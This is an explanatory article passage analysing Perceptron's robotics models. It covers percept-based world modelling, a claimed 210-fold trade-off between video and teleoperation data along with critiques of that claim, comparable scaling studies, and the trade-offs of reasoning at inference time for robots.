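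Perceptron's thesis is that models can learn much of what they need about the physical world from video and other sensor data, which are far easier to get than data on robot actions. Video of people working contains no motor commands, but a model that has learned from it how objects move and what happens when a hand closes on a cup may need fewer demonstrations to learn to control a robot arm. This resembles Aghajanyan's 2023 claim that one modality can help another, except that the scarce modality is now robot actions.

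### Predicting events instead of pixels

The fullest account of Aghajanyan's views on this is *Researching the frontier of robotics* (2026), a write-up by the venture-capital firm Bessemer of a panel it held in March 2026. Aghajanyan told the panel that the field was "really, really early on all the fundamental research", so he was not describing a method that only needed more data.

Aghajanyan was most specific about world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. Most researchers train them to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel. He said that "pixel-level reconstruction is not the best way to do world modeling" and that a "better semantic formulation" would probably make the models much easier to train.

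Five months later the company released a model built on this idea. According to Perceptron's *Isaac 0.5* model card, the model takes in a video up to some moment and predicts a "percept" of a later one. A percept is a compact description of what has changed, such as which object moved, whether a grasp held and how far a task has progressed. Perceptron derives the correct answers from the later frames, so this training also works on ordinary video with no accompanying record of anyone's movements.

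Predicting percepts instead of pixels keeps a model from using capacity on rustling leaves and reflections. But someone has to decide in advance which changes matter, which predicting pixels doesn't require. If the percepts leave out whether a surface is wet, this part of the training won't teach the model to detect it.

The approach also differs from Aghajanyan's work at Meta, where the models had to generate image tokens. Khandelwal's team later found that text interferes with that task.

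### Exchanging demonstrations for video

Isaac 0.5 is an open model with 36 billion parameters that can control robots and answer questions about video. To learn how different kinds of data substitute for one another, Perceptron trained versions of it on a grid of mixtures of general video, first-person video, teleoperation data and recordings of people using hand-held grippers. The company then measured how well each version predicted the movements in robot recordings kept out of training.

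To reach a loss of 2.50 on those movements, a model trained on 1,000 hours of general video needed about 5,900 hours of teleoperation. With one million hours of video it needed about 28. The saving is 210-fold, for 1,000 times as much video. If the trend is even on logarithmic axes, each tenfold increase in video cuts the teleoperation needed by a factor of about six, which gives the two middle rows here:

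| General video (hours) | Teleoperation needed (hours) | Hours saved by the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,900 | – |
| 10,000 | about 990 | about 4,900 |
| 100,000 | about 170 | about 820 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | about 140 |

Nearly all the saving in teleoperation hours comes from the early hours of video. The last 900,000 hours of video replace about 140 hours of teleoperation, or about half a second per hour of video. If teleoperation costs $100 an hour, adding those 900,000 hours saves money only if obtaining and training on the video costs less than about 1.5 cents per hour of video.

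That calculation is for a single robot, however. A company can use the same video for every robot it works with, whereas it may have to collect new demonstrations for each. Saving 140 hours on each of 100 robots would be worth far more.

The even trend is also an assumption, because the two endpoints would fit a curve that falls steeply and then levels off equally well. The teleoperation needed would follow such a curve if the penalties for too little video and too little teleoperation add together, as those for model size and data do in the Chinchilla formula. In that case, some minimum amount of teleoperation would be needed however much video was available.

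### What the 210-fold saving measures

Isaac 0.5 can express movements as tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. If the study's loss is the usual average over these tokens, a loss of 2.50 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12. That is much better than blind guessing, which would have a perplexity of 2,048, but it still leaves a fair amount of uncertainty about each token.

A low prediction loss doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete its task. In a test on recordings, the model predicts each movement from a position the robot reached under the original controller. When the model is in control, a small error can put the arm somewhere no recording covers, and the next prediction has to start from there. The loss also averages over every movement, but a task may depend on a few moments around the grasp.

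Jason Ma, a co-founder of the robotics company Dyna, told the Bessemer panel that the gap between 80% and 99% success is as big as the gap between zero and 80%. A study of prediction loss can't show whether video helps close the gap between 80% and 99%.

Perceptron's own training also suggests that 28 hours is not enough for a useful product. The company trained Isaac 0.5 on 100,000 hours of robot experience, about 3,600 times as much, from more than 35 robot systems. Some of that was presumably for breadth, since the model has to work with many robots. But collecting so much more data would be hard to explain if 28 hours were enough for good control.

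It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from general video. The model card states the result in terms of general video alone, but the company said in its thread on X that first-person video and hand-held-gripper recordings grew in fixed proportion to it. If so, the mixture with 1,000 times as much general video also had 1,000 times as much of the other two.

The gripper recordings are the bigger problem for the company's interpretation, because they show how a gripper moved as well as what the scene looked like. If there were one hour of them for every 100 hours of general video, the largest mixture would contain 10,000 hours of gripper recordings, more than the 5,900 hours of teleoperation at the other end of the comparison. Much of the saving might come from replacing one kind of movement data with a cheaper kind. That would still be valuable, but it would be weaker evidence of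 what a model can learn from ordinary video. Increasing general video while holding the gripper recordings and first-person video constant would isolate the effect of general video.

Perceptron designed and ran the study and benefits from the result. Outsiders can test the finished model because the company has published its weights and evaluation code, but to check the trade-off they would have to train many models on different mixtures.

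### Whether action data stays scarce

Peike Li, writing on a personal site, accepts that robot models improve predictably with more data but argues that people are scaling the wrong kind. In Li's view, the scaling law "actually runs on" motor commands and contact forces, which are scarce and appear in no online video, while pixels are very easy to get. For example, a video can show a hand tightening a lid but not how hard it grips.

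Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence takes a milder position. On the podcast of the Association for Advancing Automation, he said there was nothing wrong with other sources of data, but that they would advance the field more if added to models already trained on lots of real-world data. He also told The Peterman Post that robotics models do not yet improve along a predictable curve, because their scaling properties are still changing. If he is right, Perceptron's exchange rate between video and teleoperation may not hold after the next change in model design.

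The usefulness of video data may also change with the hardware. Jason Ma gave the Bessemer panel the example of Ego4D, a collection of over 3,600 hours of first-person video. It became much more useful as humanoid robots came to resemble people more closely, although the data stayed the same.

In an essay on world models for robotics, Joel Jang offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Jang agrees that video lacks force and touch, but suggests that learning from a lot of it could help a model learn from the smaller amounts of data that include them. Jang calculates that 100 million hours of first-person video equals about 150 human lifetimes. By the same calculation, Perceptron's million hours of general video equals about one and a half lifetimes, so there is plenty of room to collect more.

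Aghajanyan's remarks are closer to this middle position than the 210-fold figure suggests. He told the Bessemer panel that open teleoperation data, which he put at roughly 50,000 to 60,000 hours, suits the middle stage of training, but that he "probably would not" use it for the final fine-tuning that gets a robot working. So he still sees a need for robot data, and thinks the right kind depends on the stage of training. By his estimate, the open teleoperation data already amounts to about ten times the 5,900 hours. A company is more likely to lack good data for its own robot, and video is most valuable if it reduces the need for that data.

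Other groups have found scaling trends in robotics, but they varied different kinds of data and measured different outcomes. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a power law relating the amount of pretraining data to prediction error on later tasks. Smaller models stopped absorbing new data, which the company calls ossification. Researchers had seen this in language models with around ten million parameters, but in robotics it appeared at around a billion. Generalist AI interprets this as a sign that physical skill needs more computation before scaling helps. A company whose model is too small could therefore add video and see little improvement, much as modalities compete in a small model under Aghajanyan's 2023 law.

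NVIDIA's EgoScale study used first-person video and measured whether robots succeeded at tasks. According to *The Week Physical AI Proved It Obeys the Same Rules as LLMs*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, increasing the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours doubled the success rate on manipulation tasks. A higher success rate is better evidence than a lower prediction loss that video improves what robots can do. The success rate can't keep doubling for long, though, because a rate above 50% can't double again.

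*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) covers a wider range, from 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video, and reports that success rates after training on robot data rose linearly with the logarithm of the hours. The 50,000-hour collection and training code are public, so other groups can check this result more easily than Perceptron's.

The same project offers some support for Li's side. The team pretrained one model on human video alone and another on both human and robot data, then gave both further robot training. In a simulated benchmark, the two did about equally well when test scenes resembled the training scenes, at 92.1% and 92.7%. When the test scenes were randomized, the video-only model succeeded 68.9% of the time and the model pretrained on both kinds of data succeeded 84.6% of the time. The model with robot data in its pretraining therefore failed about half as often in unfamiliar surroundings,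 where broad video ought to help most. That model also takes visual goals as input, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

A video's content matters as well as its length. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model succeeded 15% of the time with objects it had never handled, and 55% of the time after further training that included human videos of new objects. But those videos were chosen for the purpose, and the method also used a few robot demonstrations. A million hours of general video would contain much less footage relevant to any one task.

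Together, these results make it likely that video reduces the robot data needed for a given level of performance. The evidence is strongest for first-person video, and none of it shows that a robot can be trained without action data. The results also don't show whether video can make up for the shortage of text, because the researchers measured robot actions, not language.

### Longer reasoning or faster answers

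A laboratory short of training data can also have the model do more computation when people use it. A reasoning model does this by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that language models can solve substantially harder reasoning problems with more inference-time computation. This requires no new text, and a user pays for the extra computation only when a question is hard enough to justify it.

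The gains from computation at the time of use have limits. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a trade-off, based on benchmark scores, between computation in training and in use. On one test of reasoning over long documents, models needed about ten times as many tokens to match models trained with roughly ten times the computation, and beyond a certain point more tokens stopped helping.

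That trade-off favours longer reasoning for rare, hard questions and more training for common ones. Under Chinchilla's even split, ten times the training computation produces a model about 3.2 times larger, which needs about 3.2 times as much computation per token to run. The smaller model needs ten times as many tokens per answer, so each answer takes about three times as much computation. A company that checks millions of camera images a day would soon recover the cost of extra training, but one that asks a few difficult questions might never do so.

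Drawing on a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Shakya (2026) explains in *On Scaling Modern Models on Modern Hardware* that below a certain model size, longer reasoning takes more computation than it is worth. The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so a long chain of reasoning can add more computation than a small model saves by having few parameters.

Aghajanyan takes no position on reasoning models in any accessible interview, post or press statement. His closest remark is about distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is a common way to give small models reasoning skills. He told the Bessemer panel that with distillation "you're essentially always chasing an ambulance," because a model can never surpass the one it was distilled from. This is a view about where training data should come from, and it is too strong as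 a general rule, since a distilled model can go on to learn from other data or from practice.

Perceptron's *Isaac 0.1*, released in September 2025, has 2 billion parameters and is meant for settings that need answers in real time. The company says the model matches or outperforms models more than 50 times its size. Even if that is true for pointing at objects and reading labels, it doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which compare models trained in similar ways on the same data.

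Isaac 0.2 followed that December in versions with 1 and 2 billion parameters. Perceptron's *Isaac-0.2-1B* model card lists optional reasoning among its main additions. According to the software company Voxel51, short reasoning traces help the model with multi-step decisions, small objects and ambiguous spatial questions. Isaac 0.2 can also zoom in on part of an image and process it again. Like reasoning, this takes extra computation, but it gives the model new visual detail, which may help more than further reasoning about a blurry object.

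The need to respond quickly limits how much reasoning a robot can do before it acts. VentureBeat reports that the Isaac 0.2 models are optimized to produce their first token in under 200 milliseconds, but when reasoning is switched on, that token may only begin the reasoning. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 100-token trace delays the answer by two seconds, which is acceptable for searching a video archive but too slow for catching a falling cup. Isaac 0.5 gains some time by planning its next movements while the robot is still carrying out the current ones.

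Mk1, the larger commercial model that Perceptron launched in May 2026, is also a reasoning model. VentureBeat gives its price as $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, 80% to 90% below leading rivals at the time. A thousand tokens of reasoning would therefore cost about 0.15 cents. Context length may be a tighter limit than price, because Mk1 can hold only about 32,000 tokens at once. If reasoning tokens count towards that total, as they usually do, a long video leaves less room for reasoning.

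Isaac 0.5 saves computation within each step instead. At each sparse layer, every token uses one shared expert and zero to eight of 256 others, so easy tokens can take less computation than hard ones. Aghajanyan's earlier MoMa design kept text and image experts apart, whereas Isaac 0.5 lets any token use any expert. The Korean journalist 마 (2026), in *메타 AI 연구소 출신이 설립한 '퍼셉트론', 뭘 만드나?*, reports the company's claim that the model costs up to 8.5 times less to run than those it was compared with.

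These choices could come from someone who doubts that longer reasoning will go far, but they would make just as much sense for someone who believes in it and sells to factories that need quick, cheap answers. Perceptron may also have started small because it lacked money. Its seed funding was reportedly $16 million, which would not pay for training a model on the scale of those from the largest laboratories.
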